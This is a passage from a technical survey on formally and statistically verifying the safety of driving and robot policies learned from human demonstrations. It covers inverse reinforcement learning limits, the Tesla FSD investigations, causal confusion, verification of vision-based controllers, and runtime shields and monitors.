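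They also prove that inferring only a reward can't always ensure safety. Suppose the rules allow a risky shortcut in at most 10% of drives, and the expert takes it at random in exactly 10%. This behavior is optimal only under a reward that gives both routes the same value. But under that reward, always taking the shortcut is also optimal, even though it breaks the 10% limit.

In simulated driving at a crossroads, the method never returned an unsafe policy, even when it learned the limits from left and right turns and the task was to go straight. It also performed well with about 200 demonstrations. When its optimiser found no policy inside the safe set, it used a controller that stopped before the junction. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning mostly avoided crashes, but they violated speed limits and following distances where these conflicted with the reward. All the demonstrations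 were synthetic.

"Safe" here means that average costs stay below a threshold, so a policy that crashes in a small share of drives could qualify. The guarantee also depends on the features. If one driver passes a parked lorry on the left and another on the right, their average position is inside the lorry. With position as the only feature, a policy that hits the lorry would match the average. The theorem doesn't apply here, because "don't hit the lorry" isn't a cap on a weighted sum of positions, but no one could detect the problem from the recordings.

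Estimating each driver's features takes a lot of data. For 200 drivers, ten features, three limits and $\gamma = 0.99$, the sample bound of Lindner and colleagues requires more than 5,500 drives per driver to keep the error in each cost below 1 (out of a possible 100) with 99% confidence, but the highD drones filmed each vehicle only once. The most restrictive assumption, however, is that every demonstrator is safe, because a single habitual tailgater would widen the safe set for every policy learned from it.

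### A driving test for values

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, start with a finished robot and ask how few questions a person needs to find out whether its values match their own. They call a policy $\pi'$ aligned to within $\epsilon$ if, judged by the human's reward $R$, it loses at most $\epsilon$ compared with the best policy from every state:

$$V^*_R(s) - V^{\pi'}_R(s) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for all } s$$

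Exact alignment means $\epsilon = 0$. Proving it requires a robot that is rational, in the sense that it always picks an action that is best under its own reward $w'^\top f(s)$, and a reward that uses the same features as the human's. The test then compares a best action $a$ in each state, by the human's standards, with every worse action $b$:

$$w'^\top\big(\Phi(s,a) - \Phi(s,b)\big) > 0$$

Here $\Phi(s,a)$ is the list of expected features if the robot takes $a$ and then follows the human's best policy. A robot that meets all these conditions is provably aligned. The strict inequality excludes the all-zero reward, which would make the robot indifferent between all actions.

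Most of the conditions are redundant, so the test can be very short. In one small grid world, the goal is worth 50 points, each ordinary cell subtracts 1 and each water cell subtracts 50. Two questions about pairs of routes are enough to verify any rational robot there. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering, and the other that it prefers crossing ordinary cells to crossing water.

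A policy cloned from human drivers has no reward function for a tester to query. The tester can only present situations and observe what the policy does, and Brown and colleagues show that this can't establish exact alignment. They give heuristics for choosing informative situations, but passing such a test proves only that the policy acted acceptably in the situations tested.

People usually can't write down their own reward either. For a simulated driving task, the researchers inferred it from preferences between pairs of trajectories and built the test from those preferences. With a synthetic human, one six-question test classified every candidate reward correctly. In a pilot study with real human preferences, accuracy was 72%, which is much too low for a safety decision, though this is only one early experiment.

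Even a robot with a perfect score could be unsafe, because the score only measures agreement with the tester. For example, a tester who likes to tailgate would approve a robot that tailgates.

### How accurate must the model of the driver be?

To infer a reward from behaviour, a method needs a model of how people turn goals into actions. The simplest one says that they always choose the best action. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, says that they choose better actions more often:

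$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\, Q^*(s,a)}$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward from taking $a$ and acting optimally afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how consistent the person is. With $\beta = 1$, a driver would brake 88% of the time if braking were worth 2 points more than accelerating.

No such formula describes people exactly. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that inference assuming perfect choice is not robust to any deviation from that assumption. Inference using the Boltzmann model, however, still identifies the right optimal policies if the demonstrator's most likely actions are the best ones and every action has some chance of occurring, whatever the exact probabilities.

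That result requires the discount factor and the dynamics to be exactly right. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that nearly correct values don't guarantee similar policies, contrary to what the earlier paper presumed. An arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can put the inferred reward 0.5 or more away from the true reward, on a scale from 0 (the two rank all policies identically) to 1.

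Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor $\gamma_1$, but the true one is $\gamma_2$. The shaping terms no longer cancel, and what remains over a drive is

$$-\Phi(s_0) + (\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma_2^{\,t}\,\Phi(s_{t+1})$$

The difference $\gamma_1 - \gamma_2$ may be tiny, but $\Phi$ can be arbitrarily large. If the difference is 0.01 and $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some useless state, the inferred reward in effect adds 10 points for every step spent there. Estimates of how strongly people discount the future vary widely, so some error in the discount factor is practically certain. The inferred reward is also sensitive in this way to errors in the dynamics.

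Small errors in the observations can also reverse the inferred preference. A Boltzmann driver who slightly prefers braking might brake 50.5% of the time. If the recordings show 49.5%, the inferred preference will be against braking.

These are worst cases, and a method that considers only plausible rewards would avoid many of them. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also cites experiments by Chan and others in which better models of human behaviour reduced the errors in the inferred reward. But an inferred reward is a poor basis for a proof, because a proof has to cover the worst case.

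### Does the driver want to tailgate?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that the problem remains even with unlimited data. It describes a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is what the person wants and $p$ is a planner that turns $R$ into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy $\pi = p(R)$.

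A driver who regularly follows 10 metres behind the car in front at motorway speed may accept the risk in order to arrive sooner, may value safety but misjudge distances, or may want to crash but be very bad at doing so. With a suitable planner, meaning a model of how the driver turns goals into actions, each explanation predicts exactly the same driving in every situation, so further recordings can't separate them. Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, since the planner could ignore the reward. An agent that doesn't know which reward is right can't avoid the risk of a large loss, because for every policy there is some reward under which that policy loses at least half as much as any policy could lose under any reward.

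Scientists usually prefer the simplest of several explanations that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, a goal and a way of planning for it, by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and find that this favours the wrong answers. "The driver wants to do exactly what the driver does" needs hardly more code than the policy itself. The reversed pair, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want, is about as short as the true one. They conjecture that a realistic account has to be longer because it must describe each human bias in detail, and they support this with examples but don't prove it. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

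The usual reply is that a few modest assumptions about people rule out the absurd explanations, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. A 2022 theorem by Skalse and Abate shows that if people's most common action in each situation is the best one by their own standards, we can rule out the explanation that the driver wants to crash.

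The same assumption fails when errors are systematic. If most drivers in dense traffic follow too closely because they misjudge the distance, the assumption implies that they want to follow that closely. Someone has to add that drivers would rather not crash, and how much time they would give up to avoid it. This is reasonable, but it means writing part of the specification by hand.

### What each guarantee covers

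| Method | What is verified | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Feature matching | The policy's average score, relative to the expert's | The features cover everything the expert cares about |
| Loop with model checker | The policy, against a written safety formula | The model and the formula are right |
| Safe set from demonstrations | The policy's average costs | Every demonstrator is safe, and the features fit the limits |
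| Values test for a rational robot | The reward, as far as it affects the best actions | The robot maximises that reward and shares the human's features |
| Values test for an unknown policy | Agreement on the tested cases | The policy would answer the same way again |

The loop with the model checker is the best choice for safety, because its requirement doesn't come from the demonstrator. A badly inferred reward makes the car slower or less human-like, but the policy still has to pass the check. No method in the table proves that a reward inferred from human driving matches what the drivers want.

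## Do learned policies inherit human mistakes, and does verification catch them?

A self-driving car may follow too closely because it learned from people who tailgate or from unsteady drivers, because it reached a situation that nobody demonstrated, or because training introduced a fault that no driver has. These causes need different remedies: more recordings of the same drivers, for instance, can fill gaps in the data but won't remove a habit that the drivers share.

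### Rolling through stop signs

In August 2023, Elon Musk livestreamed a drive with version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which had learned from video of human drivers. Musk said that no line of code told the car to stop at a stop sign. Version 11, by contrast, had over 300,000 lines of hand-written C++. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports that the car slowed down at one stop sign but didn't halt, and drove over the painted line. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that only 0.5% of people in Tesla's data actually stop.

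This is one junction on one drive, and the 0.5% is Tesla's own figure. Still, inheritance is the obvious explanation, since a policy that faithfully copied those drivers would roll through almost every stop sign. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs because regulators insisted. If Tesla relied on recordings of people who stopped, a million passes through stop signs would have supplied only 5,000 examples.

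Tesla's cars had rolled through stop signs before, because engineers had deliberately programmed them to. In February 2022, the company recalled about 54,000 cars to disable a "rolling stop" function, which let them pass some all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph. A programmed rolling stop would look the same to a bystander as one learned from human drivers, but deleting the function fixes the programmed one, while the learned one needs different training or a rule that overrides the network.

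Version 12 also nearly ran a red light during the livestream, and Musk had to intervene. Few drivers start moving while the light is red, so the network probably did not learn this by copying them.

### What the US investigation has found

An investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, also focuses on red lights. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the investigation on 7 October 2025. The investigation covers about 2.9 million Teslas and began with 58 reported incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports involve cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes of oncoming traffic.

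The reported incidents don't look much like habits copied from human drivers. In some of the crashes, the car stopped completely at the red light and then drove into the junction anyway. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a problem with how the software read that junction. Tesla has since taken action there. The investigation also covers older versions of FSD, including those with hand-written driving code, and NHTSA doesn't attribute any of the incidents to imitation.

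By December 2025, complaints had risen from 44 to 62. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asked Tesla to identify the causes of each crash, including what the system had perceived and planned. The answers could help distinguish a misread signal from a bad decision. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 17 April 2026 to finish that part of its reply, three months after the original deadline. *Feds open probe into Musk's steering-wheel-free taxis a day after he began* (Condon, 2026) reported that the investigation was still open in early September.

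A separate investigation concerns fog, sun glare and other causes of poor visibility. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the agency had upgraded it to an engineering analysis by July.

Speeding is more plausibly a copied habit, since many human drivers speed. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast near schools. In October, NHTSA began deciding whether to grant it. Even if the allegation is true, the cars might not have copied human drivers; they might have missed the signs or followed a speed setting that an engineer chose.

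### Clumsy and inconsistent demonstrators

Random errors do less damage than a shared habit because training averages them out. Suppose 100 drivers aim for the middle of the lane and each misses by about 20 cm, independently of the others. Their average position is typically within 2 cm of the middle. If they all drive 20 cm too far to the right, their average position is also 20 cm too far to the right. Acerbo and colleagues saw this smoothing in their motorway planner, which reproduced the driver's main behaviour but lost the quick variations.

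Averaging works less well when people use different methods. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. People remotely operated a simulated robot arm to do tasks such as placing a can in a bin or fitting a square nut over a peg. One dataset contained 200 demonstrations per task from a single skilled operator. Another contained 300 from six people, of whom the researchers rated two worse, two okay and two better. On the harder tasks, policies generally did worse with the larger, mixed dataset. Policies with a memory of recent observations handled the mixed data better, perhaps because those observations helped identify which method a demonstration was following. Validation error also poorly predicted which version of a policy would succeed most often.

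More recent methods try to remove bad demonstrations automatically. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on all the demonstrations and lets it attempt the task. It then trains a classifier to tell successful attempts from failures, and discards demonstrations that resemble the failures. This raised success rates by 15 to 35 percentage points. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each demonstration raises or lowers the policy's expected success. On tasks from Mandlekar and colleagues' benchmark, it matched the best existing results with less than a third of the data.

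Both methods need someone to define success. If success means arriving without a crash, a tailgater nearly always succeeds, so the filter keeps examples of tailgating.

Engineers also edit demonstrations before training. Kieto let people drive in the simulator with a keyboard, where the throttle is either fully on or off. The software smoothed these commands so that the throttle took at least a second to go from zero to full, and the clone was trained on the smoothed version. Braking stayed as recorded. The smoothing is reasonable, but it means the clone learns throttle commands that no person gave, so a fault in its throttle control could come from the driver or from the smoothing.

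### Situations nobody demonstrated

Cleaning data can create gaps in it. Acerbo and colleagues removed every lane change from their motorway recordings. They also removed moments when another car cut in, because the radar suddenly switched to a closer vehicle and the software calculated an impossible speed for it. The planner therefore had no examples of how the driver handled cut-ins.

Kieto's 2026 project shows a milder version of this problem. Its final policy learned from the simulator's autopilot, and the software kept a five-frame clip only if at least 60% of the frames agreed on whether the car was turning left, turning right or going straight. This rule excluded some clips of the car entering a turn. Only 2% of the clips showed braking, or about four minutes out of 3.3 hours. In an earlier stage with about seven minutes of manual driving, roughly one run in ten ended in a collision.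 Kieto concluded that failures are concentrated in situations with little data.

Other gaps exist because people drive well. Lin and colleagues' cruise controller, for example, never learned to brake hard because its demonstrators never had to. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving company Waymo, found that ordinary cloning was insufficient even with 30 million examples, about 60 days of driving. The researchers therefore altered some of the recordings by shifting the car sideways and turning it partway through a recorded path, then drawing a smooth path back to the original line. Some altered paths led to collisions or off the road, and the researchers added terms to the loss that taught the network to avoid these outcomes.

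Acerbo and colleagues considered this kind of alteration and rejected it. With so little data, artificial recoveries could have distorted the driving style they wanted to copy.

In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Waymo researchers Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) later combined imitation of more than 100,000 miles of human driving with reinforcement learning in simulation, where the policy lost reward for collisions and for leaving the road. This reduced failures on the most difficult scenarios by over 38% compared with imitation alone. Imitation alone already performed well on easy scenarios, which the demonstrations covered well.

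Researchers have since taken both steps further. *RAD* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a camera-based policy by trial and error in realistic 3D reconstructions of recorded drives, and still uses imitation to keep its driving human-like. The policy collided a third as often as comparable policies trained only by imitation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) uses no human data. Its policy learned by driving 1.6 billion simulated kilometres among copies of itself, and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents.

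A policy that learns this way can't inherit anyone's habits, but its reward becomes the new source of error. If the reward leaves out stop signs, nothing trains the policy to stop at them.

### How averaging can cause a crash

A learner can also turn good demonstrations into a dangerous policy. Suppose a car has broken down in the middle of a wide lane. Half the drivers pass it on the left, with their car's centre 2 m from its centre, and half pass it 2 m to the right. If the policy must output one sideways position $y$, its expected squared error is

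$$\tfrac{1}{2}(y-2)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(y+2)^2 = y^2 + 4$$

This is smallest at $y = 0$, in the middle of the broken-down car, where the error is 4. A policy that always passes on the left, exactly as half the drivers do, has an error of 8. Training therefore leads to the crash rather than to either of the safe choices, and more data from the same drivers won't change this.

Even if most drivers choose the same side, the policy can still hit the other car. If both cars are 1.8 m wide, the policy has to be at least 1.8 m off centre to avoid contact, and its average position is that far off only if at least 95% of drivers choose the same side.

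If the network outputs a probability distribution and the car follows the mean, it still hits the obstacle. If the car samples a new action from the distribution ten times a second, it may waver between left and right until it has moved far enough to one side that the distribution favors that side. Committing to several actions at a time reduces this wavering.

### Learning the wrong cause

A policy can also copy the right action for the wrong reason. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine call this causal confusion in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019). In their example, a car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking almost perfectly, so a network can learn to brake when the light is on. But when the network is driving, the light comes on only after the network brakes, so it never starts braking.

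The previous command can mislead a network in the same way. Suppose a driver starts or stops braking once every five seconds on average, and the policy issues 20 commands a second. A network that repeats the previous command matches the driver's command in 99% of frames, but it never brakes if it starts a drive without braking.

De Haan and colleagues tested this with algorithmic demonstrators, using video games modified to show the previous action on the screen. This made the demonstrator's next action easier to predict, but the resulting policies scored worse. To fix this, the researchers trained one network to work with many subsets of the inputs, then searched for the right subset by querying the demonstrator about selected situations or by letting the policy play and observing its score. ChauffeurNet had dealt with the same danger more simply, by hiding the car's past movement in half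 of the training examples.

This kind of error is hard to find by inspecting the data, because the drivers braked at the right times and the recordings are accurate. Collecting more of the same recordings only confirms that the light predicts braking.

### A guarantee against rare events

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that queries the demonstrator when it is uncertain. The paper bounds how much more likely an event can be when the imitator acts than when the demonstrator does.

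The imitator keeps a list of possible models of the demonstrator and updates their probabilities each time the demonstrator acts. It gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model assigns to it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the imitator lets the demonstrator choose.

| | Brake | Coast | Ask the demonstrator |
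|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | |
| Imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

If model A is correct, the total chance of coasting is $0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.13$, compared with 0.1 for the demonstrator. In general, while the correct model is still plausible, no action becomes more than $1 + q$ times as likely, where $q$ is the chance of asking. Multiplying these factors over a whole drive gives a simplified version of the bound for any event $E$:

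$$P_{\text{imitator}}(E) \le e^{Q}\, P_{\text{demonstrator}}(E)$$

Here $Q$ is the upper limit on the sum of the imitator's chances of asking during the drive. The bound also includes a small added term for the chance that the imitator wrongly discards the correct model. Leaving that term aside, if $Q = 3$, an event can be at most about 20 times as likely with the imitator as with the demonstrator, so a crash that the demonstrator would have once in a million drives would happen at most about 20 times in a million. But if the demonstrator tailgates in 30% of drives, the bound is above 1 and doesn't rule out the imitator tailgating in all of them.

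So the theorem protects only against actions the demonstrator would rarely take. It wouldn't have stopped a car from rolling through stop signs, because 99.5% of Tesla's drivers did that themselves.

The protection also weakens over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of $q^3$ stays finite however long the imitator runs, so the imitator queries the demonstrator less and less often. But $Q$ can grow roughly as fast as the number of steps to the power of two-thirds, so over long periods the bound helps only with events that are extremely unlikely under the demonstrator.

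The theorem also makes the demanding assumptions that one of the candidate models describes the demonstrator exactly and that the demonstrator is available to take over at any moment. The calculation is far too large for realistic collections of models. The theorem is mainly valuable for showing what careful imitation could achieve in principle.

### Which of these errors would a proof expose?

The theorem has one advantage over verification, in that it covers every rare event without anyone having to list the dangers. A verifier finds an error only if the specification prohibits it, but it can find habitual errors as easily as any others. For each kind of error in the table, one specification would expose the error, but another that sounds similar could miss it.

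| Error | Specification that exposes it | Specification it could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling through a stop sign | The car halts before the line | The car never hits anything |
| Unsteady steering | Steering changes by at most a set amount per second | The car stays in its lane |
| No emergency braking | The car never hits the leader, however hard the leader brakes | The same, if the leader brakes at no more than 2 m/s² |
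| Steering into the broken-down car | The car never hits an obstacle | The car stays in its lane |
| Repeating the last command | The car brakes when the gap is short, whatever the previous command was | The same, checked only when the car is already braking |

Verification is most useful for the last three errors, because nobody wants them and a collision rule covers them however they arose. It may even find causal confusion better than testing does, since a verifier can check combinations that don't occur in recordings, such as a short gap with the brakes off. But if the brake light appears only in a camera image, somebody first has to define the set of images to check.

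Habits are harder to catch because the people who write the specification may share them. Engineers who deliberately programmed a rolling stop would probably not have written a rule against it, and a rule learned from the behavior of the drivers the policy imitates would also permit it.

Comparing a counterexample with the most similar recordings often shows which of the four sources caused it, though the counterexample alone does not. If people did the same thing in those recordings, the policy copied a habit. If they took the right action, the learner probably added the error. If there are no similar recordings, nobody demonstrated the situation. This comparison is easy with the four numbers that describe car following, but with dozens of inputs it is hard to tell which recordings are similar.

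### When the human was right to break the rule

Some counterexamples reveal a fault in the rule rather than in the policy. Suppose a van has broken down on a road with a solid centre line. Most drivers wait for a gap in the oncoming traffic, then cross the line to get past. A cloned policy that does the same violates the rule "never cross a solid line", but obeying the rule would leave it stuck behind the van until somebody tows the van away.

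A driver waiting at a red light may edge over the stop line to let an ambulance through. A strict red-light rule forbids this, and if engineers retrain the policy until it provably obeys the rule, they remove a useful behaviour it learned from people. They could add an exception for ambulances, but the proof would then depend on the network recognising ambulances correctly. If the network mistakes a delivery van for an ambulance, the car could enter the junction on red and still satisfy the rule as the verifier checks it.

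Each disagreement between human drivers and the rules is therefore worth examining before retraining the policy. How often drivers break a rule is a poor guide to whether breaking it is justified. Almost everyone rolls through stop signs, according to Tesla's figures, while few drivers ever have to cross a stop line to make way for an ambulance.

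## What can be guaranteed for large robot policies that act from camera images?

A robot arm that works from camera images has to locate everything from those images, including the cup and the edge of the table, so its safety depends on how well it recognises them. People usually train such arms by teleoperation, which means steering the arm remotely and recording the images and commands as demonstrations. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) point out in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* that cloning these recordings needs no simulator, so the policy isn't affected by differences between a simulated robot and a real one.

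### Diffusion policies and vision-language-action models

A diffusion policy learns the distribution of actions that people chose when they saw similar images. To act, it starts from random numbers and refines them in several passes through a network until they resemble a demonstrated action. Sampling an action this way avoids the crashes that averaging the demonstrated actions can cause. Most of these policies output a chunk of consecutive actions (*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, 2025). The robot carries out the first few, takes a new image and plans again.

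A vision-language-action model also takes an instruction in words, such as "put the cup in the sink". One of the first, RT-2, represented robot actions as tokens, the units in which a language model produces text. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), RT-2's training combined web data with robot demonstrations.

Nobody has proved a safety property of an entire large robot policy that acts from camera images, and size is only part of the reason. SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, has a backbone of about 256 million parameters, less than twice the size of the VGG16 classifier, which tools have verified for small changes to single photographs. But a robot receives a different image at every step. A diffusion policy also feeds its own output back into the network, so the verifier's approximation error in one pass enlarges the set of inputs it must cover in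 the next. The policy's starting noise usually comes from a Gaussian distribution, which is unbounded, so a proof must either exclude the most extreme values or cover arbitrarily large ones.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, get further by bounding the outputs of only the last part of the policy. They leave the large image network unchanged, compress its output to a few numbers, and replace the usual denoising network with a small one whose outputs a tool can bound. Training shrinks the range of commands that could result from the camera shifting slightly on its mount.

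The final guarantee is statistical and comes from conformal prediction, which uses past errors to bound the next one. With 99 calibration runs, for example, one would shift the camera randomly in each run, record how much the commands change, and sort the 99 results. The 95th smallest result then bounds the change in a new run with at least 95% probability, provided the new shift comes from the same distribution. The bound covers only the change in the commands, which could have been unsafe before the camera shifted.

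### Replacing the camera with a learned image model

A closed-loop proof requires knowing what image the camera would produce in every state the robot could reach, and no formula gives that image. Several groups therefore train a second network to generate the image from the physical state, such as a car's speed and its distance to an obstacle. A verification tool can then track a set of states step by step through the image model, the policy and the equations of motion.

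Early versions used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which use random noise to vary the images. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, report that Katz and others did this for a taxiing aircraft in 2022. Cai and others did it for emergency braking in 2025, but their verifier left 38% of the start states undecided. Because the noise has no physical meaning, a verifier can't determine which values correspond to real conditions and has to allow for a wide range of them.

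Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, removed the noise, so their model generates exactly one image per state. They trained it to be most accurate in the parts of the image that affect the controller, and to produce images that lead to the same action as the real ones. The bounds on how well the system met its requirement were 1.9 to 69 times wider with the GAN than with their model.

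The verifier also uses simulations to decide where to split the start states. If they suggest that a region contains both good and bad starts, it cuts along the estimated boundary. Otherwise, it cuts along the quantity that most changes the controller's actions during the run. For the cart-pole task, that is often the cart's speed, which determines the next images but isn't visible in a single one. The share of start states for which the method could settle whether the requirement holds was 99% for a car climbing out of a valley, 96% for a pendulum, 92% for cart-pole and 44% for a braking car. The computing took up to about seven minutes for the simpler tasks and 13 for the others.

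These controllers have four layers, take greyscale images of 96 by 96 pixels as input, and run for 20 steps, which is two seconds for the braking car. They learned by reinforcement learning, without a demonstrator. A vision-language-action model is much harder to verify than one might conclude from the percentages.

A proof of this kind depends on the accuracy of the image model. Geng and colleagues say that their certificates hold for the loop with the generated images, not for the real system. In the braking task, runs with generated images differed from runs with camera images by an average of 4.45% of each quantity's range. If the distance ranges over 10 m, that is about 45 cm, which could turn a near miss into a collision. The camera images in this comparison came from the simulator CARLA, not a real camera. Since the image model was trained to suit one controller, a retrained controller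 would probably need a new image model.

With one image per state, the lighting also never changes. Akinwande and colleagues let physical quantities such as lighting vary within stated ranges, so a reader can tell which conditions the proof covers. It doesn't cover conditions that the ranges leave out, such as fog. They also fit the image model to the images alone, without adjusting it to the controller. Their procedure settled the rest of the braking benchmark using the old GAN, and more than 80% of a previously unverified colour version using the new image model.

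Two other approaches avoid generating images with a network. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) calculates how far each pixel can change when known objects move, which works for simple drawn scenes such as cart-pole. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes perception contracts, which assume that a network's estimate, such as the distance to the lane centre, is accurate to within a stated error. Engineers prove the rest of the system safe under this assumption, then test whether the network satisfies it. No tool can prove the contract itself, because the contract compares the estimate with the real scene. Contracts are also better suited to policies that output such an estimate than to diffusion policies and vision-language-action models, which go straight from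 image to action.

### A small network that makes the final decision

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, sidestep the camera. Their system FEARL (Foundation-Enabled Assured Robot Learning), from June 2026, splits the policy in two. A large model interprets the image and the instruction, and passes on a summary of between 12 and 128 numbers, each limited to the range from −1 to 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units combines the summary $z$ with simple sensor readings $s$, such as 11 distances from a lidar, and chooses the action. The property to verify has the form

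$$s \in \mathcal{R} \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s, z) \notin \mathcal{Y}_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{for every possible } z$$

For example, the robot must not drive forward if the rays pointing ahead all measure 20 cm or less. This property has to hold for every summary, so it doesn't depend on whether the large model interpreted the image correctly.

A tool called ε-ProVe divides the small network's possible inputs into boxes and certifies those where the network obeys the rules. Outside the certified boxes, a shield checks each action. Corsi and colleagues tested four setups in simulation.

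| Set-up | How it learned | Inputs certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disc in a flat arena | Reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | Labelled images and text, then reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, vision-language-action model | Reinforcement learning | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
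| Outdoor four-legged robot | DAgger | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any of them. Verification took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes.

The shield lowered the vision-language-action model's success rate by 12 points, although it replaced only about one action in 90. Corsi and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much a shield can reduce reward, but with 500 steps per run and 8.8% of inputs uncertified, that limit is at least 44 times the highest possible return, so any loss would satisfy it. A replaced action may take the robot into a situation the policy never trained for. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* describes a filter for diffusion policies that is meant to avoid this by using reachable sets to keep the robot on the path the policy planned.

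Even the certified region may contain some forbidden actions. ε-ProVe relies on sample points, and it guarantees with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the region breaks a rule. A robot that encountered all inputs equally often could still take about two forbidden actions in a 500-step run, and one that spent more time in a faulty region could take more. The shield wouldn't catch them, because it doesn't check actions in the certified region. With rules this simple, checking every action would take almost no computation and would catch them.

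The rules cover one step at a time. The outdoor robot works in a 16 m square. Within 2 m of a side, it may not drive forward if its heading is within 45° of straight out. A robot near the middle of a side and heading 50° from straight out can therefore drive out of the square without breaking any of the ten rules. No robot left the square in the shielded tests, but a proof that the robot always follows the rules wouldn't have guaranteed this.

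None of the small networks learned from a person. Only the outdoor robot learned to drive by imitation, and it used DAgger to imitate another network, which had been trained by reinforcement learning from the robot's exact position. The same verification would work on a small network trained to imitate human teleoperation, but it might certify less because people rarely demonstrate what to do 20 cm from a wall.

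The researchers also tested a variant of the indoor policy on a real wheeled robot in an area of 2.5 by 1.8 m. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 runs and never collided. Without the shield, it reached its goal equally often but collided in 5 of 18 runs (27.8%). If the shield made no difference, all five collisions would fall among the unshielded runs only about 2% of the time, so the shield probably helped.

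The real robot's safety depends on its lidar. When a ray returns no valid reading, the software records the maximum range, 3 m, so a surface that never reflects the beam back looks like open space. The same fault made the verified racing cars crash in their hallway. Averaging over neighbouring beams and recent scans corrects brief dropouts, but it doesn't help if the surface never reflects the beam. The 11 rays are also 18° apart, so at a distance of 20 cm a table leg almost 6 cm wide can stand between two of them.

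### Monitors that predict trouble

To use FEARL, engineers must build the policy around the small network, but they can add a runtime monitor to an existing policy. *Pre-VLA* (2026) uses a learned model to evaluate each chunk of actions before the robot executes it. This can prevent failures, but the monitor is another unverified network.

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor with a statistical guarantee. The monitor predicts the rest of a run and computes the margin by which the predicted run satisfies a rule in signal temporal logic. It then subtracts an allowance for prediction error, calculated from earlier runs by conformal prediction. Suppose the prediction keeps a robot arm at least 12 cm from a person, and in 95% of cases the actual margin is at most 5 cm smaller than predicted. The arm is then guaranteed to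 stay at least 7 cm away with 95% probability. The predictor can be any network, but the earlier runs have to come from the same distribution as the current one. The 95% is also an average over all runs, so the guarantee may fail much more often in difficult ones.

### Checking each action against a written specification

*LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system that checks a complete planned motion before the robot makes it. A language model writes the conditions that any valid way of doing the task must meet, covering the goal, the physics and the robot's limits. It writes them in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A solver then searches for a motion that meets these conditions, and a separate program checks it.

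Quantities that the cameras can't measure exactly enter as ranges. Suppose a cup weighs between 0.32 and 0.40 kg. If each of two gripper pads presses with force $N$ and the friction coefficient is $\mu$, the cup doesn't slip as long as

$$2\mu N \ge mg$$

With $\mu = 0.5$, the lightest cup needs 3.1 N and the heaviest needs 3.9 N. A planned force of 3.5 N might work, but the checker does not certify it because the heaviest cup could fall.

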